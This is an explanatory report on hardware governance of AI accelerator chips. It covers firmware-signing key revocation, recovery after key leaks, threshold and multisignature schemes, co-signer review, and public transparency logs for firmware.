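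By December 2025, Nvidia had developed software that estimates a chip's location, TRT World reported. It uses the confidential-computing functions of Nvidia's GPUs and measures communication delays with servers Nvidia runs. Nvidia planned to offer it as an optional update, first for its Blackwell chips, and was exploring support for older generations.

Customers can decline the update, so under Reber's distinction it is optional software rather than a backdoor. But smugglers can decline it too, so it is less useful against them. US chip-location bills would make location checks compulsory, which would give a foreign government more reason to ask who could order Nvidia to change the software.

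### No known order to a chipmaker

There is no publicly documented case of a government ordering a chipmaker to sign rogue firmware. The ACLU's guide calls it "uncertain" whether governments have already obtained orders to send malicious software updates.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no such orders exist, since recipients may be forbidden to discuss them. Apple's British notice became public through a press report, not an official announcement. An order may also reach very few people. In one of the ACLU's hypothetical examples, a single release manager at a software project receives a demand with a secrecy order that makes him afraid to talk to anyone about it.

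Even so, such orders are probably uncommon. The FBI unlocked the San Bernardino phone without Apple's help less than six weeks after the court's order, and a government that can buy or find a flaw avoids a dispute with the manufacturer. If rogue firmware were widely used, many employees, customers and researchers would also have a chance to notice it.

These reasons are weaker for governed chips. A government that wants to deceive a foreign verifier needs an attestation that passes, and a flaw that unlocks a device may not provide one. The government may also need to alter only a few chips, which makes detection less likely. During the Apple dispute, the computer scientist Bryan Ford proposed that devices accept only software that independent witnesses have countersigned, so that a company could not sign a version without outsiders knowing it existed.

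## Revoking and replacing a compromised key

After a key leaks, every system that relied on it has to stop accepting it and start accepting a new one. Verifiers can do both with a software update, because they store the manufacturer's root certificates as ordinary data. The same applies to the keys that sign reference values and online verdicts. Firmware-signing keys are harder to replace because the chip's fuses determine which ones it accepts.

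### Why a fused hash is permanent

A fuse starts at 0, and programming it permanently changes it to 1. According to CHIPS Alliance, the factory programs the hash of the manufacturer's keys into 384 fuses in Caliptra.

About half of those fuses, say 192, will be 1s. To switch a finished chip to a new key, a manufacturer could burn more fuses but not clear any, so the new key's hash would need a 1 in each of those 192 positions. A random hash has a 1 in 2¹⁹² chance of this, so generating new keys until one fits is infeasible. CHIPS Alliance also uses the fact that burned fuses can't be cleared to destroy fused secrets, by burning every bit to 1.

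If a chip's fuses contain the hash of only one key, the chip will accept that key for as long as the chip works. Laptops with the leaked Clevo keys have this problem. The manufacturer can put a different hash in new chips, but for old chips it can only warn the owners or replace their hardware.

A connected device can download a list of revoked keys, but an owner who controls the connection can withhold the list. A device without a network connection can use only the spare keys its manufacturer provided in advance, as Microchip's *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys* explains.

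### Spare keys in Caliptra

Caliptra's fused hash covers a list of up to four keys for ECDSA, a widely used signature method. The list also includes either up to four keys for ML-DSA or up to 32 for LMS, both of which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Each key has a revocation fuse. The firmware file identifies the two keys that signed it, and the boot code rejects the file if either key's fuse is 1 (CHIPS Alliance).

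Every firmware file needs two signatures from the manufacturer, one made with ECDSA and one made with a second method, so a thief who has only the ECDSA key cannot sign firmware that the chip will run. In CHIPS Alliance's earlier specification, the second check was optional, and a fuse controlled whether the chip checked the LMS signature.

LMS probably has more keys because each one can make only a limited number of signatures, which is 2¹⁵ (32,768) with Caliptra's settings. CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the LMS keys in several HSMs in different parts of the world, which also makes it less likely that one breach exposes them all.

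The spare keys must exist before the chip leaves the factory, because the fused hash covers them. A manufacturer that sells a chip in 2026 and expects it to last ten years has to protect keys it may not use until 2036. If it stores them beside the everyday key, a breach like the one at MSI could expose the spares too.

A manufacturer that starts with the first ECDSA key can retire three keys and still have one left. It can apparently retire the last key too, since the boot code specification makes no exception for it. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide*, which covers the larger Caliptra Subsystem, states that burning all four bits fully revokes that type of key. No ECDSA signature could then pass, so the chip would refuse all Caliptra firmware and become unusable. Neither document describes this case explicitly, so a chip designer should test it before relying on it.

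The subsystem has room for 16 key lists, or up to 64 ECDSA keys if the manufacturer fills them all. It can retire a single key or a whole list. Fewer LMS keys are available than the specification suggests, because the guide gives each list only 16 LMS revocation bits. CHIPS Alliance notes in its fuse documentation that storing the 32 bits redundantly would leave 16 or fewer usable bits, unless the hardware provides the redundancy.

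Debug keys have less protection. Caliptra checks them against fused hashes, one for each of up to eight levels of debug access, but CHIPS Alliance lists no fuses for revoking them. Each unlock requires a signature on the chip's identifier and a fresh random number. A recorded signature therefore cannot unlock another chip, but someone with the private key can produce a new signature each time.

### What happens to the last key

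Chip designs differ on whether the last key can be retired.

| Design | Fused firmware-signing keys | What happens to the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra | 4 ECDSA, plus 4 ML-DSA or 32 LMS | The specification makes no exception; without it, the chip would refuse all Caliptra firmware |
| NVIDIA IGX Orin, an embedded processor | 3 | It is permanent |
| AMD Versal, a programmable chip | 3 | Revoking it stops the device from starting |
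| Digi's embedded modules | 4 | It is permanent |

NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* explains that the IGX Orin can always start with firmware signed by its last key. Digi takes the same approach. This prevents a mistake from destroying the device, but leaves no remedy if the last key leaks. By contrast, AMD's *Key Revocation* (2020) describes a design in which a third revocation makes the device unusable.

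A company that sells embedded devices will usually want the permanent key, but a regulator might prefer a chip that stops working to one that will always accept firmware signed with a stolen key.

Spare keys also give thieves more targets. The IGX Orin accepts firmware signed with any of its three keys that hasn't been revoked. If each key independently had a 2% chance of leaking during the chip's life, the chance that at least one leaked would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. The real increase should be smaller if the spares stay offline. NVIDIA's newer Jetson Thor lets its user set an active key number and revoke the keys below it, according to *PKC Key Revocation*. The documents for both products cover embedded systems, not NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs.

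Versal reduces the use of its three anchored primary keys by having them certify secondary keys for everyday use. The chip has 256 fuses for revoking secondary keys, and AMD says a manufacturer can replace a secondary key 255 times. A leak of a primary key, however, uses up one of the three primary keys.

### Renewing a chip's identity

Revoking a firmware-signing key does not change a chip's identity. If someone steals the device secret behind a Caliptra chip's permanent identity key (IDevID), the manufacturer can revoke the key's certificate but cannot give the chip a new permanent identity.

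The owner can renew the next key, LDevID, by programming fresh random bits into the chip. CHIPS Alliance's specification divides the 256 available bits into four slots in one passage and two in another, so the chip allows either four renewals or two. A second-hand buyer may find that earlier owners have used them all, in which case the chip's identity still works but can't be renewed.

Renewal protects only against a thief who copied the device secret before delivery. An owner who can extract secrets from the delivered chip may be able to read the new bits too, so renewal does little to stop them from cloning it.

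Renewal could even help such an owner, because the chip then presents an LDevID key that the regulator has never seen, endorsed only by IDevID. The regulator should therefore require the owner to register the chip again in front of someone the regulator trusts.

LDevID certificates also have no general revocation service. CHIPS Alliance tells owners to keep a list of accepted certificates or revoke a CA higher in the chain. Revoking a CA would affect every chip that depends on it.

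### When the provisioning CA key leaks

After a provisioning CA key leaks, verifiers can no longer tell which keys belong to real chips. The leak does not reveal any chip's secret, and every real chip can still prove that it holds its own private key.

A genuine certificate contains the CA key's signature on a real chip's public key and serial number. An attacker who has the CA key can forge a certificate by using it to sign a different public key. Both certificates pass the verifier's check, and examining the signature can't reveal who made it.

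Verifiers can't use the date in a certificate to tell whether it was issued before the key leaked, because whoever signs the certificate also chooses the date. If they rejected everything dated after the leak, the thief could backdate new certificates.

To tell genuine certificates from forged ones, a verifier needs a list of the certificates issued before the leak, kept where the thief could not have changed it. This list could be the factory's production records, the regulator's register or a public log. It can be small. A Caliptra identity certificate contains a 32-byte hash of the chip's public key, so the hashes for 100,000 chips take up 3.2 MB.

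With a reliable list, the manufacturer can create a new CA and certify the same 100,000 public keys again. CHIPS Alliance already allows an owner's CA to certify a chip's IDevID key, so nothing in the chip should prevent another CA from doing so. The chips keep their keys, and verifiers stop accepting the old CA. But if the factory failed to record a real chip, that chip loses its identity, and if the thief added a fake one before anyone secured the list, the fake receives a genuine new certificate.

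Without a list, the manufacturer must either keep the old CA and accept forgeries, or revoke it and also reject every genuine chip. Recertifying the chips over the internet does not solve the problem, because the only evidence that a key belongs to a genuine chip is the certificate that nobody can trust any more. Someone would have to inspect the chips or bring them to a secure facility.

A manufacturer can reduce the damage by using several provisioning CAs. If each of 20 CAs had certified 5,000 of the chips, a leak of one CA's key would affect only 5,000. This only helps if the keys are in separate systems, because otherwise one intruder could copy all 20. Caliptra sets aside fuse bits in which a manufacturer can record which CA certified a chip.

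### Retiring a key across 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 100,000 accelerators that use the Caliptra Subsystem, and a thief obtains both private keys that sign their firmware. The manufacturer's spare keys are safe. The recovery could go as follows.

1. The manufacturer signs new firmware with the second key of each type and publishes its hash as a reference value.
2. Each owner installs the firmware and fully restarts the accelerator.
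3. The new firmware burns the revocation fuses for the leaked keys.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and obtains proof that the chip runs the new firmware and that the fuses are burned.
5. After a deadline, the verifier stops trusting every accelerator that has not provided this proof.

Step 2 will interrupt work because it requires a restart. Caliptra can normally update its firmware without one, but CHIPS Alliance requires the signing keys to stay the same during such an update. An owner in the middle of a long computation would therefore have a reason to delay step 2.

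The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because a chip that burned the fuses before the new firmware was in place would reject the old firmware and might be unable to start. In the CHIPS Alliance guide, the new firmware therefore starts first and then burns the fuse. The guide's procedure for changing to another key list also uses a hardware setting that selects the second working list. Until the firmware burns the fuses, the owner can return to the earlier version if the new one is faulty, but a thief can still use the leaked keys. As of May 2026, CHIPS Alliance was still developing the part of the firmware that recognises when a revocation is needed and carries it out.

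Step 4 needs more than an ordinary attestation. Caliptra's start-up measurements include the number of the key that verified the running firmware, but they leave out the revocation fuses. So an ordinary attestation can show that a chip has started with the second key, but not that it would reject the first.

An attestation also covers only the current boot. The owner of a chip with unburned fuses could boot approved firmware, answer the verifier, then reboot into rogue firmware signed with the leaked keys. Caliptra's cumulative register does not reveal this, because it resets to zero when the chip loses power. Burning the fuse prevents this, but the verifier needs evidence that the fuse has been burned.

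The simplest evidence of revocation comes from the new firmware, which can read the revocation fuses and add their values to the measurements that the chip signs. The verifier can trust these values if the attestation also contains the exact hash of the approved firmware, because rogue firmware would have a different hash. According to CHIPS Alliance's published fuse map, which it marks as needing an update, Caliptra's main firmware can read the revocation fuses for ECDSA but not for the other two signature methods. That may be enough, since firmware needs a valid ECDSA signature anyway.

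Another possible test is to sign a start-up file with the revoked key and check that the device refuses it, as recommended in *Revoke Secure Boot Keys on i.MX*, a guide to a family of embedded processors. A refusal is good evidence for the person at the machine, but a remote verifier would have to trust that person's report. The guide also shows a warning that programming the wrong fuse may permanently disable the device.

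Suppose that, after 60 days, the accelerators fall into four groups:

| Response | Accelerators | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| New firmware, leaked keys retired | 94,000 | Trust |
| New firmware, fuses not burned | 2,000 | Do not trust until they are burned |
| Old firmware | 1,000 | Do not trust |
| No response | 3,000 | Do not trust |

The accelerators that have not responded may be broken, in storage, on an isolated network or running a thief's firmware. The verifier cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to distrust all of these accelerators until they respond. A 94% success rate would be respectable for a software update, but here it leaves thousands of accelerators unaccounted for, which is enough for a large cluster.

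### Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates

Microsoft's replacement of its Secure Boot certificates suggests how long it takes to change a root of trust on computers already in use. Most Windows PCs rely on certificates Microsoft issued in 2011. Two had expiry dates in June 2026. One authorises changes to the lists of permitted and forbidden software, and the other covers start-up programs from other companies. A third, which covers the Windows start-up program, expires in October 2026. Microsoft issued replacements in 2023, about three years before the first expiry date.

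PCs store these certificates in rewritable memory, so Microsoft can add new ones through Windows Update. But a PC accepts a new certificate of the first kind only if the holder of its Platform Key, normally the PC maker, has signed it, so Microsoft needed many PC makers to cooperate. Some computers also needed new firmware from their makers before the change would work.

Expiry does not normally stop a PC from starting, because most firmware ignores the dates. According to Microsoft's guidance, a PC without the new certificates will still start and install ordinary Windows updates, but will miss new protections for the start-up process. Because the PC keeps working, its owner may not notice that the new certificates were never installed.

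Adding a new certificate is easier than withdrawing the old one. Microsoft has offered administrators a way to block the 2011 certificate for the Windows start-up program, because attackers can use old, vulnerable versions of the program signed under that certificate. Microsoft did not turn the block on for everyone at first. A PC that blocks the certificate also cannot start from older recovery and installation disks, so its owner has to replace them.

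Microsoft had advantages that a chipmaker with a leaked key would lack. It knew the expiry dates years ahead, could rewrite the stored certificates and already had a way to send updates to most of the machines. Its old private keys had not leaked, so updating late did not expose a computer to a thief who could sign anything. The accelerator manufacturer would have to act within days or weeks, and it could not undo any fuse it burned.

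### Owners who prefer not to revoke

The recovery plan for the 100,000 accelerators depends on their owners wanting the leaked keys retired. A cloud company usually wants this, because a thief's firmware threatens its customers. But the owner of a governed chip may benefit from the leak, because anyone with the keys can sign firmware that omits the restriction.

That owner controls the power, the network and the server that gives the chip its firmware, so they can avoid the revocation just by never starting the new version. The owner of accelerator 1001, for example, could run version 7 to answer the regulator's requests and run rogue firmware between them. If the regulator continued to accept version 7 after the leak, it would see nothing wrong in its records.

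The regulator can respond by setting a deadline for proof that the fuses are burned. An owner who needs the regulator's approval, for example to buy more chips, then has a reason to comply. But an owner who is willing to let the chip become untrusted can keep using it in secret. An owner can also claim that the chip broke or that the fuses failed to program, so the regulator may have to inspect the chip or require its return.

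A chip could enforce the deadline if it were designed to stop working without regular permission from the regulator, who would issue it only after receiving proof of revocation. If replaceable firmware checks the permission, an owner with the leaked keys can load a version that skips the check. Fixed circuits that the firmware cannot override would therefore have to verify the permission, using a key that had not leaked, and stop the chip if it is missing.

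Taking the decision away from the owner creates a different risk. CHIPS Alliance requires chipmakers to control who can burn fuses after sale, because someone could otherwise disable chips on purpose, but it lets chipmakers choose the method. An owner whose approval is required can refuse, but if the manufacturer alone can authorise burning a fuse, the manufacturer, or a government that gives it orders, could retire every key and permanently disable the chip. A foreign buyer could reasonably regard that as the kind of remote shutdown that China's internet regulator asked Nvidia about.

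Making the last key permanent would remove that way of disabling a chip, but a thief who obtained the key could then sign firmware for that chip for the rest of its life.

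## Requiring several parties to sign

Retiring a leaked key takes time and leaves some chips unaccounted for, so it is better if one leaked key is not enough to sign firmware. A manufacturer can keep its key in an HSM that signs only when several employees approve. It can also build chips that require a multisignature, which consists of separate signatures from several parties. Or it can use a threshold signature, for which several parties hold shares of one key and together make a single signature that the chip can verify like any ordinary signature.

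### One key released by a quorum of staff

Many HSMs can enforce a quorum, signing only after k of n employees have presented their smart cards. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, protects the main signing key of the domain name system this way. At each of its two sites, seven people hold the keys to safe-deposit boxes containing the cards, and at least three of them must attend before the HSM can sign.

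The chip stores and checks the same public key as before, so a manufacturer can introduce a quorum for chips it has already sold. A quorum stops one dishonest employee from signing alone. It also stops an intruder in the company's network from requesting signatures, as long as staff approve each file. If they only unlock the HSM each morning for an automated build system, the intruder can submit rogue firmware with that day's normal files.

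A quorum offers little protection against a government order when all the cardholders work for the company that receives it. ICANN chooses cardholders from several countries and from outside its staff, but it keeps the HSMs and the cards at two sites in the United States, where US courts have jurisdiction.

### Separate keys checked by the chip

For a multisignature, each party generates its own private key and never shares it. The chip needs the parties' public keys and the number of signatures to require. Its fuses hold only a hash, so five keys take no more fuse space than one, but the firmware file grows. In ML-DSA-87, the version of ML-DSA that Caliptra uses, a public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature 4,627 bytes, so five keys and three signatures would add about 27 kB to the file.

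Someone who steals k − 1 of the keys cannot sign firmware, and an order to one company produces only one signature. The file also shows whose keys signed it, which helps investigators if rogue firmware turns up.

A manufacturer cannot add this check to finished chips, because the boot code that must count the signatures is fixed. Replaceable firmware could require extra signatures on the stages that start after it, but a thief with the manufacturer's key could sign a version without that requirement.

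Caliptra already requires two signatures from the manufacturer, made with different methods. The check doesn't require one company to hold both private keys, so the manufacturer could apparently create a two-party multisignature by giving one key to another organisation, without changing the design. The two organisations would have to agree before production, when the factory programs the hash of all the keys. If a quantum computer later broke ECDSA, the holder of the other key could sign alone.

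The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for distributing software updates, has brought multisignatures into everyday use. It assigns different tasks to different roles, and its root file lists each role's keys and how many of them must sign.

- The root role signs the root file itself.
- The targets role signs the hashes of the software files.
- The snapshot role signs a list of current file versions, so that an attacker cannot combine old and new ones.
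- The timestamp role regularly signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest, so that a computer can tell when someone is withholding updates.

Someone who steals only the timestamp key cannot approve any software, so an operator can keep that key on a connected server and require just one signature. The operator can keep the root and targets keys offline and require several signatures. To replace the root keys, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new ones must sign the new root file. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, set up its TUF root with five keyholders from different organisations, any three of whom could sign.

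A chip whose keys are fixed in fuses cannot use TUF's method of replacing root keys, but a verifier can. A regulator could require three of five parties to sign a reference value before accepting it. This would work even for chips already sold, though rogue firmware would still start and fail only at attestation.

### One key divided into shares

A threshold signature usually starts with Shamir secret sharing, a way to divide a secret number so that any k of n shares are enough to recover it. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random line that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as f(x) = 7 + 4x, and hands out f(1) = 11, f(2) = 15 and f(3) = 19. The first two people can recover the secret by calculating 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. One person alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can have any value at x = 0. To require three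 of five people, the dealer uses a parabola. Real schemes do the arithmetic modulo a very large prime.

If the shareholders reassembled the key for every signature, whoever reassembled it could copy it. FROST avoids this problem for Schnorr signatures, a family that includes the widely used Ed25519. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies the protocol. In it, G is a fixed public point on an elliptic curve, s is the private key, which nobody holds in full, and PK = sG is the public key.

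1. Each participating signer i picks two random secret numbers, dᵢ and eᵢ, and sends the points Dᵢ = dᵢG and Eᵢ = eᵢG to a coordinator.
2. The coordinator sends the message m and the list of all these points to every signer.
3. Each signer hashes the public key, the message and the list to obtain a binding factor ρᵢ for each participant. It then computes R = Σ(Dᵢ + ρᵢEᵢ) and c = H(R, PK, m).
4. Each signer returns zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢeᵢ + cλᵢsᵢ. Here sᵢ is the signer's share and λᵢ is its weight in recovering the secret, like the 2 and the −1 in the calculation above.
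5. The coordinator adds up the zᵢ to get z, and the signature is (R, z).

The verifier checks that zG = R + cPK. The equation holds because the weighted shares add up to s, although nobody has computed s. The binding factors tie each answer to one message and one group of signers. Without them, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine the answers into a signature on a message that nobody had approved. The coordinator needs no share of the key, so it can delay a signature but cannot make one by itself.

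Ordinary Ed25519 and Ed448 verifiers accept signatures made with the matching versions of FROST. Caliptra's boot code checks ECDSA signatures instead, so its manufacturer would need a threshold scheme for ECDSA. NIST lists several proposals for such a scheme.

A manufacturer can divide an existing private key into shares without changing the chips that rely on it. However, outsiders cannot confirm that it has destroyed every copy of the undivided key, and it may be unable to divide a key held in an HSM that never releases it. For a new chip, the parties can create their shares jointly, so that the full key never exists anywhere.

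Caliptra also accepts any key on its list that the manufacturer has not revoked, so the manufacturer has to divide the spare keys too. Otherwise, a thief or government could use one of those. Because Caliptra requires signatures from two methods, dividing all the ECDSA keys would be enough while ECDSA remains secure, even if the manufacturer alone held the keys for the other method.

Unlike a multisignature, a threshold signature does not show who took part. Replacing a signer is also less reliable, because any k people who kept their old shares can still sign even after the remaining parties create new shares of the same key.

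| | HSM with a staff quorum | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chip stores | Hash of one public key | Hash of a list of keys, and the number required | Hash of one public key |
| What the chip checks | One signature | k signatures | One signature |
| Possible on existing chips | Yes | No, unless their boot code already counts signatures | Yes, if the old key can be divided and all copies destroyed |
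| Thefts it stops | Theft of fewer than k cards | Theft of fewer than k keys | Theft of fewer than k shares |
| Orders it stops | Almost none, if the staff work for one company | Orders that reach fewer than k signers | Orders that reach fewer than k shareholders |

### Threshold signing with ML-DSA and LMS

Threshold signing is much less mature for ML-DSA and for hash-based methods such as LMS, the quantum-resistant methods that newer firmware checks use.

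ML-DSA is difficult to split among several signers because a signer often has to discard its first attempts. It computes z = y + cs₁, where y is random, c depends on the message and s₁ is part of the private key. If z or a related value falls outside certain limits, the signer starts again, because the rejected value could reveal something about the key. A single signer can do this privately, but a group has to agree to reject an attempt without letting any member see it.

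*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, solves this for up to six parties. Each party first rejects its own unsafe contributions, and the group then checks whether the combined result fits the standard format. Ordinary ML-DSA verifiers accept the signatures, and the parties can divide an existing key. The scheme remains secure even if all but one of the participating signers are dishonest. A signing attempt between parties on different continents takes less than a second, and each signature requires an average of 21 to 1,050 kB of communication per party. Those communication figures are for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version, not for the ML-DSA-87 signatures that Caliptra checks. *Pebble*, by Kondi, Lapiha and colleagues (2026), has since proposed another design that builds on this work.

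For larger groups, *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) proposes a scheme that works with any number of parties. Signing takes two rounds of messages if most parties are honest, or one if they rely on a trusted enclave. Kao and Chang put Quorus, another scheme for large groups, at 16 to 29 rounds. In exchange for this speed, each TALUS signature leaks a little information about the key, and users must switch to a new key after about 2¹⁴ (16,384) signatures. Kao and Chang have not fully proved that the key is safe up to that limit, because part of their argument depends on a model of the best known attack.

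A firmware team that signed one release a day would take almost 45 years to reach the limit. A provisioning CA that certified 100,000 chips would need seven keys. The enclave version may also be vulnerable to physical attacks such as TEE.fail.

LMS needs a different approach because its signatures lack the mathematical structure that lets signers add their contributions together. An LMS key is a collection of one-time keys, and anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same one-time key may be able to forge signatures. Kelsey, Lang and Lucks (2025) found a way to share these keys without changing the verifier's software. A dealer creates the whole LMS key, assigns a separate batch of one-time keys to each group of people who may sign together, and gives each person the shares for their groups.

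Kelsey, Lucks and Lang (2026), in *Haystack*, consider three signers out of five very practical, but not ten out of twenty. There are 10 possible groups of three among five signers, so dividing Caliptra's limit of 32,768 signatures per LMS key among them gives each group about 3,276, which is plenty for firmware. But there are 184,756 ways to choose ten signers from twenty, far more than the number of one-time keys. The scheme also makes accidental reuse of a one-time key less likely, because several devices would have to lose track of the same key at once.

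Haystack's main weakness is the dealer, who briefly knows the entire key and could keep a copy. The dealer also produces between 0.1 and 10 GiB of data that the signers' coordinator must be able to read. Muñoz, Agudo and colleagues (2026) implemented the scheme in *Dealing Haystack* and found its performance comparable to that of other post-quantum threshold schemes. Their modified setup stops the dealer from impersonating signers during the protocol, but the dealer can still forge signatures. They also estimated the resources needed for the signers to create the key jointly without a dealer.

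Kondi, Kumar and Vanegas (2026) show in *Black-Box Threshold Signing of Hash-Based Signatures is Impossible* why removing the dealer slows signing. If most of the parties may be malicious, they cannot sign with a hash-based method just by computing hashes separately and combining the results. They have to compute the hash function jointly, which takes much longer. Haystack presumably avoids this delay because the dealer computes the hashes in advance. Kondi and colleagues consider their result a strong argument against using SLH-DSA, a hash-based standard that doesn't use up one-time keys, wherever people may need threshold signing.

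None of these schemes is a NIST standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs. By October 2026, NIST had listed 60 preliminary proposals, including three for signing with ML-DSA. Two of those three teams reported patents or patent applications that might apply. NIST had not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. A company designing a new chip can avoid this uncertainty by using a multisignature, because each party can then sign with ordinary ML-DSA or LMS in its own HSM.

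### Why independence matters more than numbers

Suppose each of n signers has a probability p of losing control of its key during a chip's life, whether through theft or an order. If these events are independent, the probability that k or more signers lose control is

P = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from n. For five signers, three required signatures and p = 5%, P is about 0.12%. With a single signer, the risk would be 5%.

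Now add a 2% probability q that one event compromises every signer. The total risk becomes

q + (1 − q)P = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 2.1%

Almost all of this total comes from the shared event, so adding more signers hardly helps. Requiring four of seven signatures would reduce P to about 0.02%, but the total would still be 2.0%. Keeping the original five signers and halving q would reduce the total to 1.1%. The percentages are only illustrative, but extra signers add little whenever a shared event is much more likely than several separate failures.

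One such shared event is an order from a government with power over several signers. If three of the five are in one country, that country's government can obtain enough signatures by itself. A limit of two signers per country prevents this and requires the five to come from at least three countries. The limit may not be enough if governments cooperate, as GCHQ and the NSA reportedly did against Gemalto.

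Signers may also share software or hardware. In 2017, researchers announced that a software library in Infineon's security chips had been creating weak RSA keys, and that an attacker could calculate some of the private keys from the public ones. Several brands of identity card, security token and computer contained those chips, so five signers who had bought different products could still all have had weak keys. A flaw in an HSM model, signing program or build server could similarly affect every signer who uses it.

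Requiring several signatures can add little protection if one company controls enough of the keys. In March 2022, thieves took more than $600 million from Ronin, a cryptocurrency network built for the game Axie Infinity. Withdrawals required signatures from five of nine validators, but Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. The operator of a fifth had temporarily allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf, and nobody revoked the permission when it was no longer needed. The thieves obtained all five signatures by breaking into Sky Mavis.

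### What happens when signers refuse

Every extra signature that a chip requires also makes it easier to block a release. If a release needs k of n signatures, any n − k + 1 signers can stop it. With three of five, any three signers can hold up an urgent security fix by refusing to sign, being unreachable or losing their keys.

The table assumes that each of five signers has the same independent 5% risk of compromise and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign an urgent fix in time.

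| Signatures required | Chance that enough keys are compromised | Refusals that block a fix | Chance that a fix is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1 | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures is a reasonable compromise under these assumptions, while requiring all five would make urgent fixes unreliable. A single cause can also stop several signers at once. For example, a government that is exploiting a flaw could order the signers in its country to refuse the fix. With a three-of-five threshold, the limit of two signers per country also prevents one government from blocking a release.

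An emergency rule that accepts fewer signatures also reduces the number of keys an attacker needs. If the chip accepts two signatures on firmware marked as urgent, a thief with two keys can mark rogue firmware as urgent. Keeping the same threshold is safer, with signers reachable at short notice and a backup key stored separately.

### Caliptra's owner signature

The owner's signature on Caliptra firmware is a strong check only if the fuses contain a hash of the owner's keys, and CHIPS Alliance makes storing that hash optional. Without it, Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware file at each cold start. Someone who stole the manufacturer's keys could create a new owner key, put it in the file and sign with it. The firmware would start, but a verifier could notice the change because the AliasFMC certificate contains a hash of the owner's keys.

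Once the fuses are programmed, requiring the owner's signature protects the owner from the manufacturer. If a government orders the manufacturer to sign firmware that spies on a foreign cloud company, the company can withhold its own signature, and its chips will reject the firmware.

Requiring the owner's signature alongside the manufacturer's does not protect a regulator from the owner, who will gladly sign rogue firmware that removes a restriction. The owner can also refuse to sign a new version that fixes a flaw in location reporting, which makes the restriction harder to maintain. The regulator needs firmware to require a signature from someone who doesn't benefit when the owner escapes the restriction.

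OpenTitan, an open design for a root-of-trust chip, instead has the chipmaker sign the first replaceable firmware stage and the owner sign the later stages, as OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes. Because the owner does not sign the first stage, someone with the chipmaker's key could replace it with one that accepts any later firmware. Caliptra's owner signature would block this attack.

To resell an OpenTitan chip, the current owner signs a command to unlock it, and then either that owner or the chipmaker endorses the buyer's keys. The chipmaker cannot unlock a chip that still has an owner, so in the normal procedure it cannot reassign the chip without the owner's consent. A chip can also leave the factory with an owner that cannot be changed. For a governed chip, this could permanently give the owner's signing role to someone other than the buyer.

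### What a co-signer has to check

A co-signer improves security only if it can recognise rogue firmware and refuse to sign it. If it receives just a file and a promise that the file is harmless, its signature records its consent without providing any assurance that the firmware is safe.

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, even though several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The thieves did not need to steal any of the signers' keys because they had altered the web interface that the signers used. It displayed a routine transfer, but the signers were actually approving a change that gave the thieves control of the wallet.

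For firmware, a careful co-signer would take roughly these steps.

1. It obtains the source code, the build instructions and a list of changes since the last version it approved.
2. It reviews the changes, especially those that affect attestation, debug access or the restriction that the chip enforces.
3. It compiles the code on its own computers and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the manufacturer's file.
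4. It checks the settings that accompany the code, such as the version number, any limit to particular chips and any instruction to burn fuses.
5. It signs that hash on a device it controls, after confirming that the device displays the same value.

Step 3 requires a reproducible build, meaning one that produces the same file whenever anyone compiles the same source code with the same tools. Many builds aren't reproducible, often because the tools insert the date or a folder name into the file. Developers can remove these differences, but the manufacturer has to disclose its tools and settings.

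A matching hash shows that the firmware came from the reviewed code, but not that the code is safe, and a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary programming mistake. A compromised compiler can also insert the same hidden function into every copy. Co-signers who all used that compiler would get matching hashes and find nothing wrong, so some of them should use tools they obtained or built independently.

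Outside auditors can do part of the review. The Open Compute Project runs a programme called Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement (SAFE), in which a manufacturer hires an approved security company to audit a product's firmware. The auditor produces a short signed report that includes the hash of the firmware it reviewed, so a co-signer can check that it has been given the same firmware to sign. However, the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditor, and each report covers only one firmware version. If all five co-signers rely on the same report, the auditor becomes another common cause of failure.

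Access to source code is likely to be the hardest requirement to meet for AI chips. CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to use Caliptra's open firmware and circuit design unmodified, so a co-signer can review them without special permission. But Caliptra is only a small part of a chip, and the rest may be closed, as much of the H100 is. A manufacturer could let co-signers inspect closed code under a secrecy agreement, at its own premises if necessary. They would still need to compile the code with tools they trust and take away the resulting hash, so that they could check that the code they had read was the code they were signing.

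## Public logs of firmware and device certificates

Outsiders who can't review a manufacturer's source code can still limit the damage from a compromised key. If chips or verifiers accept only firmware whose hash is in a public log, a thief or a government may still get rogue firmware signed but can't use it secretly.

A transparency log is a public, append-only record in which anyone can detect later deletion or alteration. An ordinary list, such as the one NVIDIA's manifest service provides, does not qualify, because only people who had kept the original entries would notice if any were replaced. With a transparency log, they would need to have kept only a 32-byte hash.

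### How a Merkle-tree log works

Most transparency logs use a Merkle tree, which combines pairs of hashes repeatedly until one remains. If a log has eight entries, each with the name, version number and hash of a firmware release, the tree combines the eight entry hashes into four, then two, then one.

1. The log's operator hashes each entry, which gives h₁ to h₈.
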